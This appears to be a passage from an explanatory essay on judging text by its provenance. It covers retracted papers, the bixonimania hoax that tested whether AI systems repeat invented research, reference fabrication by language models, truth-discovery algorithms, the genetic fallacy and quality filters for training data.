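All of these signals are added after publication, and they are easily lost when a training set is built. A PDF downloaded before the retraction has no watermark. A program that extracts the main text of a marked page may discard the warning along with the menus. The marked and unmarked versions share almost all their wording, so MinHash will treat them as near-duplicates, and a developer who keeps only one may keep the unmarked one. The retraction notice may also enter the training data, but as a separate short document that might not repeat the article's claims, so a model could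 learn from both the article and the notice without connecting them.

### What models do with retracted papers

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three downloadable models, without web access, on 161 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Thelwall gave each model the title and abstract of each paper and asked whether the journal had retracted it.

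GPT OSS 120B correctly identified 29 of the 161 papers (18%), Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 identified 19 (12%). These were famous cases, so the models would probably do worse on ordinary retractions. The models had learned something, since all three identified the same 14 papers and chance would have produced an overlap of about one paper at most. But their explanations were usually wrong. For example, Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to fabricated data, among other concerns. The journal wrote in its notice that the paper "does not accurately reflect the provenance of the investigated materials" and raised concerns about its electrical measurements.

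False alarms were rare. When Thelwall gave the models the titles and abstracts of 34,070 other papers, they wrongly described a paper as retracted in 28 of almost 49,000 usable answers. But retractions are rare too, so even this low rate can produce more false warnings than correct ones. Cureus, an online medical journal, reports having retracted 0.2% of its articles. At that rate, a collection of 100,000 papers would include 200 retracted ones. A model that performed like these would find about 30 of them and wrongly flag nearly 60 other papers.

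The models did much better when the text contained a warning. Three papers in the comparison set had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and when given the full text, the models gave the right answer in eight cases out of nine. In the main test, a common reason for wrong answers was that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction. The models also could not tell from the content which papers deserved to be retracted. When Thelwall asked whether papers contained clear errors in their methods, Gemma 3 answered yes for at least 97% of the papers from every journal.

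In an earlier study, *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini rate the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers 30 times each, without asking directly about retraction. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors* describes a follow-up in which the team asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 61 claims from the retracted papers was true. ChatGPT agreed about two thirds of the time. Some of those answers may have been correct, because a retracted paper can contain true claims, but at least one claim it accepted had been shown to be false more than a decade earlier. ChatGPT 4o-mini is now an old model.

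A research assistant that searches the web could check a paper's current status, but it might not. An MIT Technology Review article from September 2025, reposted by the research blog beSpacific, describes tests with questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. Among assistants built to find sources, Elicit referred to five of the papers, Perplexity to 11 and Ai2 ScholarQA to 17.

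In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay reports better results for one well-publicised retracted paper on mentorship in science. Tay turned the paper's title into a question and put it to eight academic search tools. They retrieved and summarised the paper, but several, including Ai2 ScholarQA and one mode of Elicit, also flagged the retraction. A single famous paper is an easy test. Tay points to a harder one, in which a user uploads a PDF of a retracted paper. The system gets the text without searching for it, so it may never see the page with the retraction warning.

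### Bixonimania

Retracted papers usually began as real research, but bixonimania, the eye disease in the earlier example, was invented from the start. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* identifies its inventors as Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team. They wanted to see whether language models would filter out misinformation. In early 2024 they began circulating two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on the preprint server.

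The papers describe pink or dark eyelids caused by exposure to blue light, and they contain many warnings that the research is invented. The results section of *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* reports 92% accuracy and adds that "this entire paper is made up". The paper also calls the people in its dataset fictional, labels one of its references "Fictional Reference" and thanks a professor at "The Starfleet Academy".

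The second paper, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), went online on 6 May 2024. It reports recruiting "fifty made-up individuals" and credits its funding to the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery", but it never states that the whole paper is invented. A dermatologist would have noticed other problems. The paper sorts its participants into skin types with letters such as Q to Z, while the real Fitzpatrick scale has six types, numbered I to VI. Both papers also define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, roughly the range from green to red.

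Several AI systems nonetheless presented the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine, citing *Nature*, reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini said that excessive exposure to blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of the answers were to questions about eyelid colour that did not name the disease. Futurism reports that the search engine Perplexity also presented the disease as real, and that in 2026 ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was probably made up, then a few days later said it was real. These are individual answers, so they do not show how often the systems made the mistake.

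Osmanovic Thunström was surprised that AI systems took preprints so seriously. The dates make it hard to know how much the preprints contributed to the earliest answers. The first went online on 26 April 2024, so of the answers given that month, it can explain only those from the last few days. The second appeared in May. The Medium posts are a likelier source for any earlier answers, since the first preprint cites a Medium page accessed on 30 March. If so, those systems repeated a claim from a blog with no DOI, a weakness that people who plant web pages also exploit. The short delay between publication and the answers also suggests that the systems found the text by searching the web, because developers rarely retrain a model within weeks.

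The preprints had a clearer effect on the medical literature. In November 2024 Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. Its paragraph on screen time describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cites the second preprint. A reader who looked up that reference would have found a real document with the right title and authors, and would have had to read it to discover the problem.

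Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publication. Its notice, *Retraction* (2026), gives as the reason three irrelevant references in the article, including one to a fictitious disease, and says that the editors no longer have confidence in "the accuracy or provenance of the work". The authors disagree with the decision. The notice does not claim that their measurements were wrong. The authors found, for example, that patients with more severe dark circles spent more time looking at screens, which may be true even though bixonimania does not exist. A retraction applies to the whole article, so it cannot show which claims are false.

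The server withdrew the second preprint on 10 April 2026. Its record, now titled *Withdrawn*, describes the content as fabricated and no longer includes the paper. But a copy of the old page still contains the full text, along with the line "You are already at the latest version". Training data that includes that copy will also include this false assurance that the paper is current. A copy of the Cureus article from before its retraction has the same problem, and it lacks the jokes that might have alerted a careful reader.

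### When the reference itself is invented

The Cureus paper cited a real document about a nonexistent disease. Language models often make a different error, citing documents that nobody wrote. A program can catch many of these errors by looking up the DOI and comparing the registered title with the one in the reference.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They removed a reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it, including a DOI or an identifier from PubMed, an index of medical papers. The models could not search the web. The researchers then looked for each title in four indexes and classified 24,518 responses.

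| Outcome | What the check found | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | A real paper, with at least one identifier that leads to it | 30.9% |
| Partial match | A real paper, but no identifier that leads to it | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | A title that matches no paper in the indexes | 55.4% |
| Declined | No reference, because the model refused to give one | 1.7% |

Some of the partial matches had identifiers that worked but led to the wrong paper. One model gave the title of a real heart study with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics. A program that tests only whether an identifier works would accept this reference.

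The overall figure includes small and old models. For the five models released in 2026, the fabricated share was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of its references. Even verifiable references often contained mistakes, typically a correct first author followed by invented co-authors. Topaz and colleagues tested no model released after May 2026. They expect that looking up real records would reduce the problem. They did not check whether the real papers supported the passages, a check the bixonimania citation would have failed.

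Invented references now appear in published work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. Some references had always failed to match any known work because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they measured how far the failure rate had risen above its level before language models came into wide use. They estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Most of the affected papers had only a few among many real ones. The method estimates the total across the collections but cannot prove that any particular unmatched reference is invented.

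Reference checks can also expose an invented paper whose own DOI works. The second bixonimania preprint cites a 2023 article on "Bixonimania Management" in a dermatology journal, although the hoaxers only introduced the disease in 2024. A program that searched for that article and failed to find it could have flagged the preprint. This check would miss a more careful fraud that cited only real papers.

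### Why publication still counts for something

On average, a claim in a medical journal is more likely to be true than one on a random web page, so a developer who prefers journals will probably get more accurate text. A few hoaxes do not refute this. The improvement comes from the work that people do before and after a DOI is registered, not from the registration itself. Authors have to describe their methods, editors and reviewers turn papers away, and other researchers later try to use or repeat the results.

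These stages vary widely in how much they catch. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected from arXiv, a large preprint server. By August 2025, the rate of invented references was about 4.5 times as high in the rejected manuscripts as in accepted ones. Light screening therefore removes some of the worst material, even though the moderators were not systematically checking references, but an estimated 78.8% of the invented references still got through. The team also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented ones survived peer review and editing and appeared in the published versions.

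These figures are about references, not how well reviewers catch false findings. Reviewers probably spend most of their effort on a study's own methods and results, and less on passing remarks about other people's work, such as the bixonimania sentence. If that is right, publication is better evidence for an article's main findings than for its background statements. A model trained on the article learns from both, with nothing to indicate which statements the reviewers examined closely.

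A developer who wants the benefit of review therefore needs to know what kind of object a DOI identifies. The registered metadata usually distinguishes a preprint from a journal article, but "journal article" covers both careful and careless journals. Retraction rates are a poor guide to the difference. Cureus says it has published 108,394 articles and retracted 227, but a low rate could mean that few articles are wrong or that few people have checked them. Retractions also take time, so a training set collected in 2025 could include the Cureus article after it had passed peer review and before anyone had retracted it, when even a perfect check of its DOI and retraction status would have found nothing wrong.

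## When origin is evidence of truth

Readers who trust a medical journal over a random web page are treating the origin of a text as evidence that it is true. This is often reasonable, but it takes more than a genuine document. The full argument runs as follows:

1. The document comes from source S.
2. S is reliable on this kind of question.
3. The document asserts the claim *p*, as opposed to quoting it, telling it as fiction or stating a view that S has since abandoned.
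4. So *p* is probably true.

Authentication, whether by a signature or any other means, supports only step 1. A reader needs separate evidence for steps 2 and 3.

### Testing the steps

Suppose a leaflet with the health ministry's logo tells parents that a child's second vaccine dose is due at twelve months. The ministry's past accuracy is a reason to believe the leaflet only if the ministry issued it, which a valid signature would establish. Often, though, a program can identify only who hosts a text, even though what matters is who wrote it. The preprints on bixonimania, the invented eye disease, did come from the preprint server that hosted them, but their named authors did not exist.

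Step 1 may seem unnecessary, since an anonymous leaflet can also be right, but its readers then need some other reason to believe it.

Step 2 is limited to one kind of question because a company that lies about its battery may be accurate about everything else. But it is hard to decide how narrow a "kind" should be. If the kind covers only this battery's safety, there may be no earlier claims to count. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, notes a similar difficulty with belief-forming processes, which can be defined narrowly or widely.

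More fundamentally, the usual signs of reliability may not be good ones. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts making judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be right than novices, or even than chance, and adds that they are vulnerable to much the same biases. In fields where this holds, a professor's title does little to support step 2, and the argument can work only if somebody has measured how often the professor is right.

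A source can also lie about the subject it knows best, as the battery company did. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, a mathematical account of how people respond to political sources, treats a source's expertise separately from the direction and strength of its bias. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not prove distortion, because companies may choose to fund research on their more promising drugs. But readers need to know who funded a study to allow for possible bias, so a good provenance record would include the funder.

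Step 3 can fail even when the author is genuine and an expert. A pharmacologist may publish a novel about a fictional poison. A doctor's 1980 textbook that blames stress for stomach ulcers is still authentic, even though the doctor may have changed their mind after researchers found that a bacterium causes many ulcers.

The line between assertion and other kinds of text is not always sharp. A novel asserts nothing, but it may be a good source on the streets of Victorian London if the novelist studied the street plan. A program that discarded all fiction would lose that information, but treating fiction as assertion would also lead it to learn invented details as facts, such as the effects of a made-up poison.

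### How much a signature adds

A short formula shows what the argument is worth in a given case. Let *g* be the chance that the document is genuine, *r* the source's reliability on such questions, and *f* the share of forgeries whose claim happens to be true. If the document does assert the claim, then

P(true) = g·r + (1 − g)·f.

The first term covers the case in which the document is genuine, and the second covers forgery. Suppose 80% of documents like this one are genuine and 20% of the forgeries make a true claim, so *g* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2. For a source with reliability 0.9, the probability that the claim is true is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. A perfect signature raises *g* to 1 and the probability to 0.90. The table repeats the calculation for two less reliable sources.

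| Source's reliability (r) | Without a signature (g = 0.8) | With a perfect signature (g = 1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.90 | +0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.30 | +0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The change equals (1 − g)(r − f). A signature therefore helps most when forgeries are common and the source is much more accurate than its forgers. In the last row it lowers the probability, because the source is wrong more often than its forgers. No signature can raise the probability above *r*. An unsigned page from the source in the first row is still far more credible than a signed page from the source in the second.

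All three numbers depend on the claim as well as the source. Few people would bother to forge a bus timetable, but many might forge a central bank's announcement that a large bank has failed, so *g* is lower for the announcement even if both documents carry equally trusted names.

What a reliability of 0.3 means also depends on the number of possible answers. If there are two, a source that is right 30% of the time is less accurate than a coin flip, and a reader should believe the opposite of what it says. If there are ten equally likely answers, a guess would be right 10% of the time, so the same source provides useful evidence, although each answer it gives is still probably wrong.

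The formula also treats all of a source's claims of one kind as equally believable, even though some are more believable than others. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann that takes the content into account. In it, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect flips a coin. The reader starts with a probability that the source is reliable and a probability that the claim is true, and updates both after seeing the report.

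Suppose the reader is initially 80% confident that the source is reliable. If the claim seemed 50% likely beforehand, hearing it from this source raises its probability to 90% and leaves the reader's confidence in the source unchanged. If the claim seemed only 1% likely, hearing it raises its probability to about 8%, but the reader's confidence in the source drops to about 7%. This is because a reliable source would rarely make such a claim, while a source that answers by coin flip would make it half the time.

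In experiments by Collins and colleagues, people reasoned roughly in this way. Participants rated claims such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium", which the researchers attributed either to a nurse or to a drug addict. They gave more weight to claims from reliable sources and thought less of sources that made unexpected claims.

This habit protects people from nonsense, but it also leads readers whose starting opinions are wrong to distrust the sources that could correct them. The first accurate report of a surprising discovery also damages its source's standing, at least until other evidence arrives. *Knowledge through social networks* discusses the habit as one of two strategies for dealing with a stranger's claims, along with assuming that the stranger is moderately reliable.

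### Estimating reliability without an answer key

The direct way to find *r* is to check a sample of a source's claims, but this takes a lot of work. According to *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), which tests methods for resolving conflicts between sources, the checked answers available for real datasets generally cover less than 10% of the data.

Truth-discovery algorithms are designed to work without such answers by using the disagreements between sources. According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015), these algorithms all give more weight to sources that often provide true information, and count information as true when reliable sources support it. This is circular, so the algorithm works in rounds. It gives every source a starting weight, uses the weights to decide which answers are probably true, uses those answers to revise the weights, and repeats the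 last two steps until the results stop changing.

In an example from *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009), five sources list where five computer scientists work, and only Source 1 is right about all of them.

| Researcher | Source 1 (all correct) | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
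| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Univ. of Washington | Univ. of Washington | Univ. of Washington |

With only the first three sources, a simple vote gives the right answer for everyone except Carey, for whom each source has a different answer. An algorithm can break this tie using the other four rows.

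*Knowledge-Based Trust*, a 2015 paper by Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, gives one way to weigh an answer by the accuracy of its sources. It assumes that a source with accuracy *A* gives the true answer with probability *A* and each of *n* possible false answers with probability (1 − A)/n. A source's support therefore multiplies the weight of an answer by nA/(1 − A). With a starting accuracy of 0.8 for every source and ten possible false answers, the multiplier is 40.

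In the first round, any answer that two of the three sources support gets a probability of 0.97, while Carey's three possible employers get 0.31 each. The algorithm then estimates each source's accuracy, without being given any correct answers, by averaging the probabilities of that source's answers. This gives 0.84 for Source 1, 0.66 for Source 2 and 0.47 for Source 3, so Source 1 counts for more in the second round. The probability that Carey works at UC Irvine rises to 0.60, against 0.21 for AT&T and 0.10 for BEA, and it keeps rising in the next round.

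### Knowledge-Based Trust

Dong and colleagues applied this idea to the web. They define a site's trustworthiness as the probability that a fact it states is correct, so stating few facts doesn't make a site less trustworthy. The facts are simple statements such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA), which 16 programs extracted from web pages.

These programs made far more mistakes than the pages did. In the paper's example, four pages gave Obama's nationality as American, two gave it as Kenyan and two did not mention it. Five extraction programs nevertheless produced twelve readings of "USA" and twelve of "Kenya". Counting each reading as a claim would produce a tie and might attribute the programs' errors to accurate pages. Knowledge-Based Trust therefore jointly estimates whether each program read the page correctly, whether the fact is true and how accurate the page is. It used 2.8 billion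 extracted facts to score 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

They compared the trust scores with PageRank, Google's measure of popularity based on links between pages. Across 2,000 randomly chosen websites, the two were almost unrelated. The researchers examined 100 sites with trust scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by trust. Many people link to a site because it is entertaining, which has little to do with its accuracy.

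Most of the 15 sites that failed the manual check failed because the extracted facts were trivial, and none failed because its facts were wrong. A website about Hindi films can score well by stating over and over that its films are in Hindi. This is a serious limitation, because a high score on facts that nobody would get wrong is weak evidence about harder claims on the same site. The method also measures only claims that fit its format, such as a nationality or a date of birth, which excludes medical explanations and political arguments. More than a billion pages each gave the programs only one fact.

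The method worked better when the researchers set each site's starting accuracy by comparing its facts with Freebase, a large database of facts. This roughly halved the error in judging which facts were true, though they also measured that error largely against Freebase, which exaggerates the improvement. The gain still makes sense, because a purely circular method can settle on the wrong answers if inaccurate sources agree with each other, and some independently checked facts make this less likely.

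Methods in this family still serve as baselines. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) tests language models against them on conflicting records, such as flight times from 38 sources. Other systems do not estimate reliability. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, assigns it by type of source.

### Ten copies of one witness

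Sources 4 and 5 both copied from Source 3, and Source 5 added an error about Stonebraker. With these two sources back in the table, a simple vote gives the wrong employer for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy, because Source 3's mistakes now have three votes each.

Weighting sources by accuracy makes this worse. After the first vote, Sources 3 and 4 appear to be right about all five researchers and Source 1 about only two, so the algorithm gives the copies more weight in the next round. In one set of simulations by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, methods that estimated accuracy but ignored copying did worse than simple voting.

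Their solution uses shared mistakes to detect copying. Independent sources often agree on the true answer, since there is only one, but they rarely choose the same false answer out of many. Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time, there are 100 possible false answers and a copier copies 80% of its entries. If one source copies the other, the two are about 400 times as likely to share a given false answer but only 1.2 times as likely to share the true one, so a shared true answer is hardly any evidence of copying. The algorithm estimates which answers are false, uses them to find probable copiers, discounts the copied votes and repeats. In the example, ignoring Sources 4 and 5 and weighting the rest by accuracy gives the right answer for all five researchers.

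The three researchers also tested this on 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about the authors. For 100 books, they compared the results with the names on the covers. Simple voting was right for 71% of the books, weighting by accuracy alone for 79%, discounting copies alone for 83% and doing both for 87%. Allowing for similar spellings brought this to 89%. A vote among only the ten shops that others seemed to copy most was right for just 58%, so being copied was evidently no sign of accuracy.

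Copy detection is weaker against people who plan around it. In simulations with 25 ordinary sources, even 1,000 falsifiers could not overturn one true answer if they consisted of a leader and others who simply copied it. But four were enough when the leader was right about everything else and the others copied only 80% of the time. An attacker can therefore build a good record on easy questions and use it to support a single lie. Falsifying five answers took more than 700 such falsifiers.

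Shared mistakes can expose copying only when sources make many comparable claims, because a single claim has no pattern to find. The Google team had not solved copy detection at web scale and listed it as future work. Suppose ten news sites report that an airline has gone bankrupt. Each might have its own informant, or nine might have repeated the tenth. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, mention false reports that did spread this way, including a second bankruptcy of United Airlines and a premature obituary of Steve Jobs. Identical wording may reveal the copying, but if each site has rewritten the story, only a record of where it got the story will.

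Goldman gives a proof that mere copies add nothing. Suppose X makes a claim *p* and Y then makes it too. The strength of their combined evidence is the product of two ratios:

[P(X claims p | p is true) / P(X claims p | p is false)] × [P(Y claims p | X claims p, and p is true) / P(Y claims p | X claims p, and p is false)].

If Y is just as likely to repeat X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Someone who repeats only 40% of what X says, chosen without regard to truth, also adds no evidence.

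If a witness answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, one report supporting a claim raises its odds from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Ten independent reports of this quality would raise the odds to about a million to one, but ten copies of one report leave them at 4 to 1.

A repeated story is still some evidence of truth if the repetition is partly independent. Suppose an editor phones the airline before reprinting the story and therefore reprints 90% of true stories and only 30% of false ones. The second ratio is then 3, and the odds become 12 to 1. A useful provenance record would therefore show whether anyone checked the story as well as where they got it. People seem to find independence hard to judge unaided. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* notes that repeated exposure to the same source can raise confidence in a claim,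 as though several sources had agreed.

### Is it a fallacy to judge a claim by its source?

Logic textbooks warn against the genetic fallacy, judging a belief by its origin instead of its content. Klement gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only to win votes. The position may still be correct. If this warning always applied, step 2 of the argument would be a mistake, and so would most uses of provenance as evidence.

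Klement argues that if a belief came from a process that produces far more true beliefs than false ones, its origin is a good reason to think it true. For instance, someone with normal eyesight who sees a cat on a mat in daylight from a few feet away is almost certainly right that the cat is there.

A claim's origin is rarely evidence that the claim is false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time, so getting a belief from one is no evidence that the belief is false. Only a source that is wrong more often than chance would provide such evidence. For the same reason, a forgery or a retraction does not by itself show that a claim is false.

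Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* also distinguishes testimony from argument. A liar's testimony deserves little credit, but a liar may still make a valid argument, which a reader can check by examining it. Readers can judge an anonymous mathematical proof by its steps, whereas the credibility of an anonymous report that a bridge has collapsed depends on who saw it. Most documents contain both testimony and argument. Any competent reader can check a research paper's reasoning, but has to take the authors' word that the measurements were made.

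Judging by source is therefore most defensible when the reader cannot check the claim directly. The essay *The Genetic Fallacy* illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue. Someone who cannot follow the millions of positions it examines can still trust its moves because they understand how it searches. This reasoning is weaker when the claim is easy to check. Someone with a calculator at hand should check an accountant's sum rather than accept it on authority.

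Philosophers disagree about how much a hearer must know about a speaker before believing them. Reductionists, following David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons cannot rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason to doubt it.

*Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a Stanford encyclopedia entry on how people learn from what others tell them, sets out the main objections to each view. Non-reductionism seems to permit gullibility, since it would let a reader believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website as long as nothing looked wrong. Reductionism seems too demanding, because if a reader must ask Bill to confirm that Alice is reliable, and Carly to confirm that Bill is, the checking either goes in a circle or never ends. It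 would also mean that a traveller in a strange city could not justifiably believe a passer-by's directions to a hotel. For text from the open web, gullibility seems the more serious worry, because anonymous pages are common and some people publish them to deceive.

Goldman considers a narrower problem that arises under any theory of testimony, which is what a layperson can do when two experts disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and their track records. To use the last three, the layperson has to know who the experts are. Authentication provides that information, but it cannot show that an expert is reliable.

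Goldman thinks a track record may be the best of the five sources of evidence. Laypeople would seem unable to use it, because if they could tell which of an expert's answers were right, they would not need the expert. Goldman answers that some claims become easy to check later. In 2001, hardly anyone could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether there is one. A forecaster who keeps getting such questions right must know something, and laypeople can conclude this without learning any astronomy. Similarly, a car owner can tell whether a mechanic's advice fixed the car. Laypeople can then extend some of their trust in proven experts to the people those experts train or vouch for.

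This helps less with experts whose claims never become easy to check, such as historians who disagree about a king's motives. Goldman also accepts that laypeople will only occasionally know the relevant track records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to this line of work, agrees that novices have little hope of settling the issue themselves, but doubts that assessing the experts will reliably lead them to a better-justified judgment.

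When an expert has no track record, people tend to judge the expert by performance instead. Goldman allows that an expert who answers every objection, while the opponent answers none, has probably mastered more of the subject. But quick, smooth delivery is much weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. The written equivalent is fluent, well-organised prose, which anyone with a language model can now produce for any claim, true or false, with almost no effort.

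## What "quality" means in training-data filters

Developers choose training text partly by how well it is written. They cannot look up the track record of every author in a web crawl, so they give each page a quality score. Since 2019 these scores have drawn on readers' votes, resemblance to trusted collections, surface features such as punctuation, and an AI model's rating of how useful a page would be for teaching. Some of these signals may correlate with truth, but very few filters try to measure it directly.

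### Votes, trusted collections and surface rules

OpenAI built WebText, the training set for its 2019 model GPT-2, from pages linked in Reddit posts that had at least three upvotes. An upvote can mean that a reader found the page useful or funny, or agreed with it.

OpenAI did not release WebText, but *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) analysed an open replica. Just 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top. The rule counted votes on single links, but in practice it favoured a small number of publishers. It also favoured the interests of Reddit's users, 71% of whom were male and 59% aged 18 to 29 in 2016. The Google team found that PageRank was almost unrelated to accuracy. PageRank counts links rather than votes, but the finding is still a reason not to expect votes to be a good guide to accuracy.

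OpenAI wanted far more text for GPT-3 in 2020 and turned to Common Crawl. Its developers trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to distinguish a collection of Wikipedia, books and WebText from unfiltered crawl pages. They then kept mostly the crawl pages that resembled the first collection, though a random element let some low-scoring pages through. Origin mattered only when the developers chose the training examples. The classifier scored pages by their words, so a page written like an encyclopaedia article could score well no matter who had written it.

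Other developers used fixed rules, which take little computation to run on billions of pages. The builders of C4, an early dataset, dropped pages with fewer than three sentences, lines without closing punctuation and any page containing a word from a list of obscenities, according to *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), an IBM paper on a dataset of about 10 trillion tokens. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024), an NVIDIA study of how to build training sets, gives a longer list of rules, including limits on average word length and the share of lines that start with a bullet point. Rules like these remove menus, error messages and strings of keywords. They can also remove accurate text, since a list of banned words catches some medical and legal pages.

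IBM's team added a readability formula, the McAlpine EFLAW score:

score = (number of words + number of words with three letters or fewer) / number of sentences.

A lower score means easier reading. "The Moon is made of rock" has six words, three of them short, so it scores 9. "The Moon is made of cheese" is false but also scores 9. The team noticed that pages on science and medicine tend to be harder to read, so it set different thresholds for different subjects to avoid discarding good pages.

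### How a classifier turns examples into a score

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out the usual procedure for a filter that learns from examples:

1. The developers choose a small collection of good examples and take a sample of the same size from the crawl.
2. A program turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its wording.
3. Training finds the weights for these numbers that best separate the good examples from the crawl sample.
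4. The classifier gives every page in the crawl a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the page came from the good examples.
5. The developers keep pages above a fixed score, or a fixed share of the crawl, such as the top 10%.

If the classifier were perfect, the score of a page *x* would be

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_good(x) is how common such a page is among the good examples and p_web(x) is how common it is in the crawl. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio between the two. The table works this out for an invented crawl with four kinds of page.

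| Kind of page | Share of good examples | Share of crawl | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step explanation | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.97 |
| Forum answer | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.75 |
| News and everything else | 9% | 29% | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Spam | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Suppose that a fifth of the step-by-step explanations in both collections are wrong. Wrong explanations then make up 6% of the good examples and 0.2% of the crawl. The ratio is still 30, so wrong explanations score 0.97, the same as correct ones.

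Truth can affect the score only if wrong explanations are rarer among the good examples than among similar pages in the crawl, and also read differently from correct ones. The first condition may often hold, for instance if the examples come from a well-edited encyclopaedia. The second often fails, because a page that gives the Moon's distance as 348,000 kilometres, instead of about 384,000, can otherwise be identical to a correct page.

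### Grades for teaching value

In 2024 the AI company Hugging Face released FineWeb-Edu, whose filter predicts the grade a page would receive instead of comparing the page to a reference collection. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how its developers had a large language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, grade 460,000 random web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Running that model on the entire crawl would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller model to predict the grades and kept pages with a predicted grade of at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion tokens and removed about 92% of the original dataset, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a language model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu.

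*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), a critique of such filters, reproduces the grading instructions in full. A page earns its first point for some basic information on an educational topic and its second for a little more, even if the writing is disorganised. The third point requires coherent text that introduces ideas from school curricula. The fourth is for pages that resemble a textbook chapter, with a clear and consistent style and nothing too advanced for grade school. The fifth is for outstanding pages that are thorough and easy to follow.

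None of the five criteria concerns whether the page is correct. Llama may still have given lower scores to pages with errors it detected, but a clear lesson with a plausible mistake could meet every criterion. An accurate research paper would lose points for being too advanced.

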